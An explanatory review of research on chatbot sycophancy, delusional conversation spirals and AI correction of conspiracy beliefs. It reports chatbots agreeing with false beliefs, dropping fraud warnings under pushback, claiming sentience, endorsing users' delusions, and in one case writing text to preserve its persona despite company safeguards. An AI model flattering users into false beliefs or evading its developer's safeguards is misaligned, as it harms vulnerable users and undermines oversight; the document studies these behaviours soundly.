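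The researchers reduced sycophancy more by having a model turn the user's statement into a question and answer that than by telling it not to be sycophantic. This remedy resembles Daniel's habit of asking what would show that he is wrong.

The pasta question has no right answer, so this experiment can't show whether a user's wording leads chatbots to give wrong answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models that anyone can download on 42,608 factual questions. Each model answered every question first with no suggestion from a user, and then again after a user had suggested a right or wrong answer in one of 21 wordings.

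Averaged over nine subject areas, the models switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one about 20 per cent of the time, and from a wrong answer to the user's right one about 53 per cent of the time. A user who states a belief therefore makes a chatbot less likely to dispute it, whether it is true or false.

A hedged suggestion ("I am not very sure") had less effect than any other wording, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Claims of expertise and social pressure had almost the same effect as their opposites, and *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) likewise found that a user's stated expertise had a negligible effect. The wording with the largest effect presented a wrong answer as something "we" think, which cut accuracy from 57 to 28 per cent. Seo and colleagues caution that this wording also attributes the wrong answer to the model, so the model may have been continuing a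 scenario rather than deferring to a user.

Some of the suggestions counted as wrong were also debatable. Models often switched answers when asked what kind of animal a water moccasin is, but "snake", "reptile" and "viper" are all reasonable answers.

If humble people hedge more when they write, a chatbot should confirm their mistakes less often and defer to them less when they are right. But the researchers and their software wrote the messages in both experiments, so we don't know whether people who score high on intellectual humility type "I'm not sure", or whether they do so on the subjects where they are wrong.

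### Distress and warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how a friendly chatbot responds to a user's feelings. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

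The table shows how many more wrong answers the warm models gave than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 |

In one example, a user says he feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects him, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

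Retraining a model can damage it in ways unrelated to warmth, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which makes warmth the likelier cause of the warm models' added errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test. A developer who relied on such tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

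Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer tone didn't make the same advice more persuasive. Warmth training, however, changed the advice itself. A company that wants people to keep returning to a companion app has a reason to train for warmth, so an engagement incentive could increase agreement with false beliefs even if nobody rewarded agreement directly. This is an inference, since the experiment tested the training and not a company's motives.

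The warm models' additional errors fell slightly when the user's message expressed deference, which suggests that expressing great trust in a chatbot does not necessarily invite agreement. Similarly, in Seo and colleagues' test, a user who added "I always trust AI expertise" got much the same answers as one who said she would be evaluating the response.

Sadness is a state rather than an epistemic trait. A sad user who is very careful about evidence could still get worse answers than a cheerful user who asks the same thing. Ibrahim and colleagues tested single messages without real users, so we don't know how often people would believe the errors or what they would write next.

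### Memory and earlier conversation

A user's earlier messages can affect a chatbot's answer even when the latest message is neutral. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks, each sending an average of 90 queries in one continuous conversation. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without that history and compared the answers. They used a version of the test in which a model says whether the user did anything wrong.

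A short profile of the user, like those that commercial chatbots store as memories, increased agreement the most for three of the models. Agreement rose by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout changed little with a profile but agreed 25 per cent more with the full conversation. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

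Part of this effect may be unrelated to the user. Llama 4 Scout agreed 15 per cent more, and Gemini 9 per cent more, after an artificial conversation that contained no information about the participant. In explanations of political topics, however, the models' answers moved towards a participant's views only when the models could infer those views from the conversation.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) examined three memory systems that carry information between conversations and found that they may also increase sycophancy. These systems extract short notes from a conversation, retrieve the relevant ones later and add them to the model's input.

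Stored history could undo the benefit of asking an open question. Suppose Ruth mentions in March that antibiotics cleared up her flu, and the chatbot saves a note about it. When she asks in November what to take for a heavy cold, her message contains no opinion, but the chatbot may use the note and answer as if she had repeated the claim. None of these studies tested that case. Jain and colleagues also didn't measure the students' epistemic traits, so their results can't show which kinds of users have stored histories that make a chatbot most agreeable.

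### A persuaded investor

Chatbots don't always agree with users who arrive convinced. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) describes 3,360 conversations in which seven chatbots advised on twelve investments, some legitimate, some risky and some fraudulent. The user began by asking for an honest assessment in half of the conversations and was already enthusiastic in the other half.

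The strength of the chatbots' warnings about the fraudulent investments averaged 4.57 for the neutral user and 4.64 for the enthusiastic one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Powdthavee had predicted weaker warnings for the enthusiastic user. No chatbot endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first reply, whereas 13 to 14 per cent of the 1,201 people who took the adviser's role did.

The chatbots were more reluctant than the human advisers to recommend anything, endorsing only 44 per cent of the legitimate investments compared with the advisers' 78 per cent. But they gave almost no warnings about those investments, so general caution can't explain the whole result.

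Users then pushed back in a second message, for instance by saying that they had done their research or that other people were investing. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.3 points on average, and in one conversation it dropped the warning and gave the user a checklist for going ahead. Llama's warnings weakened by 0.8 points and GPT-4o's by 0.5, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. The kind of pressure users applied made little difference, much as in Seo and colleagues' test. Outright reversals occurred in only nine of 3,350 observations.

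The results may differ from those of the other experiments because of the subject. A guaranteed return of 40 per cent a year is a well-known sign of fraud, and developers may give safety rules priority over pleasing the user. A quarrel between sisters has no such warning sign. Powdthavee does not settle on an explanation. The conversations also lasted only three rounds, and GPT-4o mini's results show that a good first reply doesn't guarantee a good second one.

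The effect of a user's message also depends on the model. In Dubois and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was considerably more sycophantic than GPT-5. Anthropic tested its own models and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance.

### The logs of 19 delusional conversations

Researchers can see a whole feedback loop only in long conversations where both sides change. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of the users came from a support group, the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some of the others. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusion.

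The logs held 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand. After reading samples, a team that included a psychiatrist settled on 28 codes for things such as a user expressing a delusional belief or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model then read each message together with the three before it and rated from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. For most codes, a score of 7 counted as a match.

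The researchers checked 560 of these labels themselves. Their agreement with Gemini (0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was close to their agreement with one another (0.61). The labels are therefore about as reliable as human ones, but people often disagree about what counts as delusional.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 per cent of theirs, and more than 80 per cent of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues note that such messages could prolong conversations, or could become more likely as conversations go on.

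In one case, a user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then told the user that the text had given it a kind of consciousness. The user's request shaped the chatbot's reply, which then became part of the user's next message.

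### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* estimates how strongly users and chatbots influenced each other in what appear to be the same 19 people's logs. An overlapping team labelled each of 390,447 messages as endorsing a delusion or not. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3 per cent of their messages, compared with 28.6 per cent for the chatbots.

The statistical model uses earlier messages that endorsed a delusion to predict whether the next message will. Each earlier one adds to the log-odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This effect then fades at a steady rate. If another delusional message arrives before the first one's effect has faded, the two effects add up.

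Suppose a user writes that he has discovered a new force of nature. His message can make the chatbot more likely to endorse the idea, and make him more likely to return to it later. If the chatbot endorses it, that reply can influence both the user's later messages and the chatbot's own. The researchers estimated a strength and a half-life for each of these four paths, with each half-life counted in turns of the speaker being influenced.

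| Path | Initial strength, in log-odds | Half-life, in turns | Average influence over the logs, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The effect of a user's delusional message on the chatbot starts out by far the strongest, but it shrinks by 78 per cent with every chatbot turn. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out weaker but shrinks by only 58 per cent with every user turn, so it is the larger of the two after roughly two turns. Each speaker's messages also affect that speaker's own later messages, and this effect shrinks by only about a quarter per turn.

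On average, the chatbot's earlier replies roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply (a log-odds increase of 1.09). For about a quarter of its replies, they raised the odds more than sevenfold. The user's earlier messages had an effect that large on only 2.8 per cent of the user's messages.

The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the strongest on average, mainly because it endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users did, so the effects accumulated further. Per message, this influence was similar in strength and half-life to users' influence on their own later messages.

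In Chandra and colleagues' simulations of spiralling users, each reply depends on the opinion the user has just voiced, so the chatbot's earlier replies don't directly influence its later ones. A simulation that included this influence might predict longer spirals, because the chatbot could continue with a false idea after the user had begun to doubt it.

### Prediction and cause

The model tests whether the chatbot's past messages help predict the user's next one, beyond what the user's own past messages already predict. They did, which is why the two-way model fitted better than the one-way version. This makes it less plausible, though still possible, that the chatbots merely echoed delusions that would have developed anyway. With so many messages, even a small improvement in prediction would be statistically significant.

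A shared cause could produce the same pattern. If a user stays awake all night and becomes more delusional, both the user and the chatbot may produce delusional messages for hours, and the model could count some of this as influence. An experiment would distinguish influence from a shared cause, but the researchers point out that deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical.

The labels could also exaggerate how long influence lasts. The software used the three previous messages as context when labelling each one, so a delusional reply may have made the next message look more delusional than it was. The labels were also less accurate for users than for chatbots. When the software labelled a message delusional, most human raters agreed for 75 per cent of the chatbot's messages and 67 per cent of the user's. Noisier labels usually make an influence look weaker, so the user's influence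 may be larger than it appears in the table.

### Is sycophancy to blame?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* defines sycophancy as the two paths of influence between user and chatbot. Sycophancy in this sense doesn't alone explain how delusional conversations continue, because the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies had more influence. A chatbot trained to stop agreeing with whatever the user has just said could still repeat its own false claim from an hour ago.

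Flattery was also too common to explain, by itself, why the chatbots endorsed delusions when they did. If more than 80 per cent of their messages showed signs of sycophancy but only 28.6 per cent endorsed a delusion, then at least half of all their messages were sycophantic without endorsing one.

But sycophancy can still contribute to a consistent reply, because the earlier replies that a chatbot sticks to may have been sycophantic. If it agrees on Monday that the user has discovered a new force and builds on the idea until Friday, the model attributes much of Friday's reply to the chatbot's own past replies, even though the chatbot began by flattering the user. The user may also want consistency, as did the one who kept restoring a chatbot's personality.

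The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the chatbot is agreeing with the latest message, asking neutral questions should help. If the cause is the chatbot's own earlier replies, the user may do better to start a new conversation with memory off, and developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing something false. These logs can't show how well corrections work, because the model covers endorsements but not refusals or disagreement. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that escalation weakened substantially when the chatbot's replies took account of how delusional the user's current language was, so a chatbot may be able to interrupt the loop before it builds up.

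A chatbot's behaviour after a long exchange may also vary by model. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) mentions earlier work in which five models behaved differently from one another as context accumulated. At least ten of the 19 people in the logs mostly used GPT-4o, and nobody recorded which model eight of the others used, so another chatbot's earlier messages might have less influence on its later ones.

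### What 19 harmed users can't show

The researchers chose these nineteen cases because the conversations had gone wrong, so they can't show how common such conversations are. The 15.5 per cent figure is also a share of messages from people who were already showing delusional thinking, so it doesn't measure what share of chatbot users become delusional.

Because of the same selection, we can't tell which chatbots or traits raise the risk. GPT-4o may be prominent in the logs only because it was ChatGPT's default model for much of the period. Even if all 19 people had scored high on credulity, we would still need to know how credulous other heavy users are. Neither paper reports a measure of credulity, humility or self-checking, and Moore and colleagues didn't receive people's age or gender for the logs that came through the support group.

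In the statistical model, the chatbot's estimated influence on the user varied between people, with a standard deviation of 0.62 around an average of 1.25. If this influence follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of people would fall between 0.63 and 1.87, a threefold range. User traits could explain some of this variation through moderation. The user's influence on the chatbot also varied, which could reflect elicitation. But 19 people are too few to estimate such differences well, and they came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, which people whom a chatbot barely influenced would seldom have joined.

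## When does a chatbot correct a false belief, and in whom?

A chatbot can weaken even firmly held conspiracy beliefs if it is told to argue against them and answers a believer's own reasons with evidence. The effect is larger in people who trust AI, and probably in people who think it important to consider evidence against their views, but most other traits make little consistent difference. Researchers paid the participants and chose the chatbot for them, so these experiments can't show who would seek out such a conversation.

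### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence, from two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

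For the treatment group, the researchers gave the chatbot each participant's reasons and rating and told it to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The conversation had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

Belief fell by 21 per cent in the first experiment and 19 per cent in the second. Relative to the control groups, belief fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but in the first experiment 27 per cent of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

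The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. About 14 per cent didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original ratings, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. About 26 participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, and the chatbot did not significantly reduce their belief. That is reassuring, but with so few people the estimate is very imprecise.

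### Facts did most of the work

The 2024 chatbot combined evidence, politeness, long replies and an apparently neutral source. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 people.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original method | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
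| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed clearly from the original. It still told people that their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking them to think about the victims of 9/11. Most of the other groups had only about 130 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more, and tone or length could still have a small effect.

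In a second experiment with 903 people, the full conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons reduced it by 10.3 points, or 79 per cent as much (95 per cent interval 58 to 101), so most of the effect doesn't require a back-and-forth. The default chatbot that narrowed differences in the experiment with 30 decisions may have worked similarly, by telling people things they had overlooked.

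### Does it matter whether the source is an AI?

People might accept these corrections because they see a machine as impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They had 955 people talk to GPT-4o, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Neither the label nor a more human-like tone made a significant difference.

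In Boissin and colleagues' study, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. The study had no control group that talked about something else, so some of this fall may have happened without the arguments. The "expert" label was only partly convincing. In later comments, 45 per cent of the group that saw it clearly described a human, while 21 per cent suspected an AI.

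*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that the label did matter. The experiment covered COVID-19 conspiracy theories and involved 554 British and American people with negative attitudes to the vaccine. A chatbot labelled as an AI reduced belief by 7.9 points compared with an unrelated chat. The reduction was 13.8 points when participants thought they were talking to a person, such as a trainee journalist.

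Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted they were talking to a human. The people who remained may have been the easiest to persuade. If those 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, the average fall in that group would have been about 9 points instead of 13, not much more than the 7 points under the AI label. The researchers suggest that people may also be warier of AI on health, or warier of AI in general than they were a few years ago.

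Both experiments show that the method doesn't depend on people deferring to a machine. But the source still matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot corrects economic misconceptions less well when people think it is politically biased.

### Who changed their minds most?

The counter-evidence experiments measured many traits. The table shows how each one related to the size of the effect in the 2024 and 2026 papers by Costello and colleagues.

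| Trait or starting point | Relation to the effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Larger effect with more trust, in three experiments combined |
| Trust in institutions | Larger effect with more trust, measured in one experiment |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Larger effect at higher scores, but measured afterwards |
| Importance of the theory to the person | Smaller effect in 2024, not significant in 2026 |
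| Strength of initial belief | Some variation in 2024, none detected in 2026 |
| General tendency to believe conspiracy theories | No significant relation |
| Friends and family who share the belief | No significant relation |
| Education, religiosity and politics | No consistent relation |

The evidence is strongest for trust in AI. Each additional point on a seven-point trust scale was associated with an effect about 2.1 points larger (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 3.2). People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points. Participants rated their trust before they named a theory, so the conversation couldn't have influenced their ratings, whereas it could have in the experiments on personal conflicts.

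In these experiments the chatbot was usually right, so people who trusted it more ended up with more accurate beliefs. This fits the earlier evidence that people who like AI give more weight to both its approval and its criticism.

Open-minded thinking is the trait closest to intellectual humility in these experiments. Costello and colleagues analysed 623 people from the first 2024 experiment and found that the effect was 3.7 points larger for each additional standard deviation of open-mindedness. This implies an effect of about 12 points for people one standard deviation below average and about 20 points for people one standard deviation above.

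This is evidence of moderation, because the researchers randomised who received the arguments, but it is fragile. Although the significance test gave p = 0.009, the Bayes factor was 1.09, so the data were about as likely without the relationship as with it. Participants also completed the open-mindedness scale about 12 days after the conversation, so whether they had changed their minds may have affected how they rated themselves. Average scores were practically the same in the treatment and control groups, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people who had changed their minds could have rated themselves higher and the others lower.

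Even if the relationship is real, it concerns how people respond to a chatbot that disagrees with them and has good evidence. We can't infer from it whether open-minded people would also resist a chatbot that agreed with their conspiracy theory.

Chatbots may correct a belief less when it is more important to the person who holds it. In the 2024 experiments, the effect among people who rated their theory most important was only 5.8 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 11.4. In the 2026 experiment, it was 9.8 points for important beliefs and 14.7 for less important ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). However, importance explained only about 0.3 per cent of the variation between people in the 2024 experiments.

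Much of that variation remains unexplained. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Esther Boissin says her team wants to understand why some people revise their beliefs and others don't "even when they receive the same information."

### Asking questions and showing several viewpoints

A chatbot can also try to weaken a belief without supplying facts. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, built one called Chip on GPT-4. Street epistemology is a way of talking to people about how they came to a belief and how reliable their reasons are. Chip asked users one question at a time, such as what reservations they had and how they would view contrary evidence. It had instructions not to praise their answers. One user, who believed that Jeffrey Epstein had been murdered, told Chip that undeniable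 proof would change their mind.

Other participants wrote down either their reasons for believing a theory or their reservations about it. Belief fell significantly in every group, and no method was significantly better than another. The published regression implies that belief fell by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after talking to Chip, and by about 0.7 after writing down reservations. Counter-evidence usually reduced belief by at least 10 points out of 100, or 1 point on Chip's scale, although the participants and theories differed.

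Chip's effect may be even smaller than the measured 0.4-point drop, because Meyer and colleagues had no control group that rated a theory twice without reflecting on it, and high ratings often fall when people answer again. In the 2024 counter-evidence experiments, control groups' ratings fell by 1 to 3 per cent. The drop with Chip was about 5 per cent of a typical starting rating, so repeat rating probably explains only part of it.

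Reflection also weakened ordinary beliefs about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much as it weakened conspiracy theories. Such questions seem to lower confidence whether or not a belief is true. Chip asked people a question like Daniel's about what would show that he was wrong, but it couldn't give them the answer.

People who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that these people were really reporting how sure they were of being right. The most conspiracy-minded third did not change significantly either, but the evidence that they respond less to Chip is weaker. In the published regression, the relation between conspiracy thinking and change in the chatbot group could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14), whereas the relation between importance and change is much clearer (p ≈ 0.001).

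A chatbot that presents several viewpoints may attract people who would avoid a debunking chatbot. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Shreya Dubey and colleagues, with 177 and 58 people. Their chatbot offered eight headlines about climate change, four from mainstream science and four that opposed climate action or called climate change a hoax. People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than other participants did and were more willing to use such a chatbot again.

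However, in the first experiment these people spent less time on the mainstream summaries than on the alternative ones. The researchers measured trust and intentions, not whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. Dubey acknowledges that giving both sides equal space can also make a settled question look open.

| Method | Evidence of correction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence | Large falls compared with unrelated chats | Someone must know which beliefs are false |
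| Reflective questions | Small falls, with no untreated group | Weakens ordinary beliefs too |
| Several viewpoints | Belief change not measured | May give false claims equal standing |

### Can a chatbot make people humbler?

A chatbot could try to change how people treat all their beliefs instead of correcting one. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* reports a randomised trial of this approach with 400 Americans. Half had a conversation with GPT-4.1 in three stages of about four minutes each.

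In the first stage, participants recalled what intellectual humility involves and explained it in their own words. In the second stage, they applied it to situations and analysed their own responses. In the third, they came up with new examples of humility helping or its absence causing trouble. The chatbot kept its replies short and ended each with one open question. The control group chatted for the same length of time about pets, firefighters or health care.

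Participants completed the six-item Leary humility scale before the conversation, immediately after it and two weeks later. Scores rose by 0.26 points out of seven in the treatment group and by 0.07 in the control group, a difference of about 0.19 that was unchanged two weeks later. In the treatment group, 14.5 per cent of participants improved by more than measurement error would normally explain, compared with 4.5 per cent in the control group.

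The researchers report an effect size of 0.46 immediately and 0.41 after two weeks. These figures make the gain in humility sound larger than it is, because they are relative to how much individual scores changed over time. Relative to how much people's humility differed at the start, the gain is about 0.25 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 60th percentile.

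Participants may also have learned from the conversation how a humble person would answer the questionnaire. They spent 12 minutes discussing the value of openness and of revising beliefs, then answered questions about whether they were open to new information and reconsidered their opinions. The two-week follow-up makes a brief wish to please the researchers a less likely explanation, but participants could still have remembered what they learned.

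A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better-calibrated beliefs. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each hold ten beliefs and are 90 per cent sure of every one. Seven of Ruth's beliefs are true, and nine of Daniel's are. A conversation about humility then makes both of them 70 per cent sure of each belief. Ruth is now well calibrated, but Daniel, who was well calibrated before the conversation, has become too doubtful.

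We can measure the error in each belief by counting a true belief as 1 and a false one as 0, then squaring the difference between that number and the person's confidence. Ruth's average error falls from 0.25 to 0.21, while Daniel's rises from 0.09 to 0.13. Neither has learned which of their beliefs are false. The trial didn't measure whether participants' beliefs were accurate or well calibrated, so we don't know whether their judgement improved. The paper cites research in which humbler people make more accurate judgements and forecasts, but raising someone's humility score may not give them the skills that high scorers usually have.

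### Who would choose to be corrected?

Counter-evidence from a chatbot can change people's minds even though they prefer agreeable chatbots and might not have chosen the conversation. In the experiments, the researchers decided what the chatbot would do, and participants had a reason to finish. In *Just the Facts*, people signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and relatively few left once they found out. This makes it less likely that only people who wanted a debate took part. But the study doesn't show what participants would do at home, where they could close the window or open a chatbot that agreed with them.

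In the three-group 2026 experiment, 5.1 per cent of people in the full debunking conversation left before the final rating, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in the unrelated chat and 0.8 per cent of those who got a single message. Only 26 people left in all, so this is at most weak evidence that some found the debate unpleasant.

Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to engage with a debunking chatbot. Low uptake would greatly reduce the chatbot's overall effect. Suppose 1,000 people believe a theory and the chatbot would reduce belief by 13 points in anyone who used it. If only 50 use it, average belief among the 1,000 falls by 0.65 points. Even if those 50 are unusually open-minded and move by 20 points each, the average falls by only one point.

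The people most likely to use a chatbot that corrects false beliefs might be those who already trust AI and like to test their views. They also seem to change their beliefs the most, so results from volunteers could overstate the effect on people in general. In Dubey's experiments, conspiracy believers liked a chatbot that treated their views as worth hearing, which gives some hope of reaching others. But that appeal might disappear if the chatbot then argued against those views.

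A single message may be easier to deliver than a debate. Costello and colleagues suggest showing accurate, tailored AI summaries to people who search for conspiracy-related terms. In the 2026 experiment, however, participants first wrote out their reasons, which the chatbot could then address, whereas a search for "moon landing fake" reveals much less about a person's reasons.

An ordinary chatbot could also correct people who came to it for something else, so they wouldn't have to seek out a debunking tool. Its developer would have to accept that some users may dislike being corrected, as some participants seemed to dislike the objective chatbot in Naveed and Fain's experiment. None of these conspiracy studies tested whether people came back after being corrected.

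The same methods can spread false beliefs. Costello and colleagues warn that a chatbot without safeguards could use tailored arguments to convince people of conspiracy theories. They leave open whether it would be as persuasive when arguing for something false. Someone could also use reflective questions to make people doubt things that are true.

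## Which experiments can separate the user, the chatbot and the incentive?

No single experiment can separate all three. If researchers measure people's traits and then randomly assign them to a chatbot, they can learn what the chatbot does and whom it affects most. They have to randomise something else to learn whether a trait causes the differences between people, whether the user's wording prompted the chatbot's answer, who would choose an agreeable chatbot, or what a training reward does. They also need far more participants than most sycophancy experiments have had.

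### A basic design

To test whether intellectual humility changes the effect of an agreeable chatbot, researchers could have participants complete a humility questionnaire and a test of self-checking a few days before the conversation. The delay matters because someone who has just answered questions about admitting mistakes may be more careful than usual.

On the day of the experiment, each participant reads a statement, such as "antibiotics clear up flu", and rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is to be true. The researchers then randomly assign participants to four groups. The first group thinks about the statement alone for as long as the others chat. The other three each discuss it with a different chatbot: a default one, a neutral one that gives the evidence for and against, or a sycophantic one that supports whatever the participant believes. Everyone then rates the statement again.

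| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Default and no chat | What an ordinary chatbot does to beliefs |
| Sycophantic and neutral | What agreement does |
| Sycophantic and default | What more agreement would add |

The no-chat group is essential, because without it the experiment with 30 decisions would have made a correction look like harm.

If the researchers know which statements are true, they can score belief (which side of 50 a person is on), confidence (how far she is from 50) and accuracy (how close she is to the right answer). Some participants should start out right and others wrong. If everyone started out wrong, a person who simply ignored the sycophantic chatbot would seem to have good judgement. With both groups, and a neutral chatbot that offers good evidence, the researchers can see whether humble people give good answers more weight than bad ones or just resist everything.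 The results might not apply to quarrels, which have no right answer to score.

### Reading the regression

A regression can test whether the effect depends on humility. For the sycophantic and neutral groups, it is

final belief = b₀ + b₁ × chatbot + b₂ × trait + b₃ × chatbot × trait + b₄ × starting belief + error.

"Chatbot" is 1 for the sycophantic version and 0 for the neutral one. "Trait" is how many standard deviations a person's humility is above or below average, and "starting belief" is how many points their initial belief is above or below average. The values below are invented and apply to people who start out believing something false.

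| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 50 | Final belief of an average person who talked to the neutral chatbot |
| b₁ | 6 | How much higher that person's final belief is with the sycophantic chatbot |
| b₂ | −4 | Difference in final belief for each standard deviation of humility, with the neutral chatbot and the same starting belief |
| b₃ | −3 | Change in the sycophantic chatbot's effect for each standard deviation of humility |
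| b₄ | 0.7 | Difference in final belief for each additional point of starting belief |

The sycophantic chatbot's effect on a person is therefore 6 − 3 × trait. The chatbot would move Ruth by 9 points if she is one standard deviation less humble than average, and Daniel by 3 points if he is one standard deviation humbler than average. The coefficient b₃ measures moderation. A large b₂ would show only that humbler people end up believing the falsehood less with either chatbot.

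The meaning of b₁ depends on how the researchers code the trait, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose humility scores run from 1 to 7, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the researchers enter the raw scores, b₁ becomes 21, which is the predicted effect on someone who scores zero, a score no one can get on this scale.

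With all four groups, the regression includes a term for each of the three chatbots and an interaction between each chatbot and humility, with the no-chat group as the baseline. To test whether humility matters more with the sycophantic chatbot than with the default one, the researchers subtract the default chatbot's interaction coefficient from the sycophantic chatbot's.

### Does the trait cause the difference?

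Even a clear b₃ doesn't show that humility protects people, because the researchers randomised the chatbot but not humility. Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, distinguishes which people a treatment affects more from whether changing a trait would change the treatment's effect.

Suppose the sycophantic chatbot moves the beliefs of people who know about medicine by 2 points and everyone else's by 10, whether or not they are humble. If 80 per cent of humble people and 20 per cent of the others know about medicine, the chatbot moves humble people by 3.6 points on average and the others by 8.4. Humility then predicts the effect, even though making someone humbler would not change how far the chatbot moves them.

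Adding knowledge to the regression as an ordinary control wouldn't solve this, because it would account for knowledgeable people having different final beliefs but not for the chatbot moving them less. Bansak proposes splitting the data by treatment instead. Within the sycophantic group, the researchers compare humble people with less humble people who are equally knowledgeable. They do the same within the neutral group, then subtract one difference from the other. In this example, the result would be zero, which is correct.

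The method works only if the researchers have measured everything else that matters, which they can rarely be sure of. It also requires that the chatbot hasn't changed the trait or the controls, so they should measure both before the conversation.

Knowing who is affected is still useful, because a developer could take more care with users like Ruth without knowing why they are easier to sway. But a course in humility would help them only if humility itself affects how easily they are swayed.

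To test directly whether humility protects people from a sycophantic chatbot, researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to a short humility exercise and the rest to an equally long exercise about something else. They could then assign everyone at random to a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. The exercise protects people if it reduces the sycophantic chatbot's effect on false beliefs, but humility is the likely reason only if the exercise didn't also teach them to distrust chatbots or to guess what the researchers hoped to see.

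Checking is easier to change than humility. The researchers could require half of the participants to look the statement up in a reference work before giving their final answer. That would show how checking affects their answers, but not whether people who score high on a checking test would check on their own at home.

### How many people?

Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. If N people are split equally between two chatbots, the average effect has a standard error of 2 ÷ √N standard deviations. An average effect of 0.30 therefore needs

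N = (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.30)² ≈ 350.

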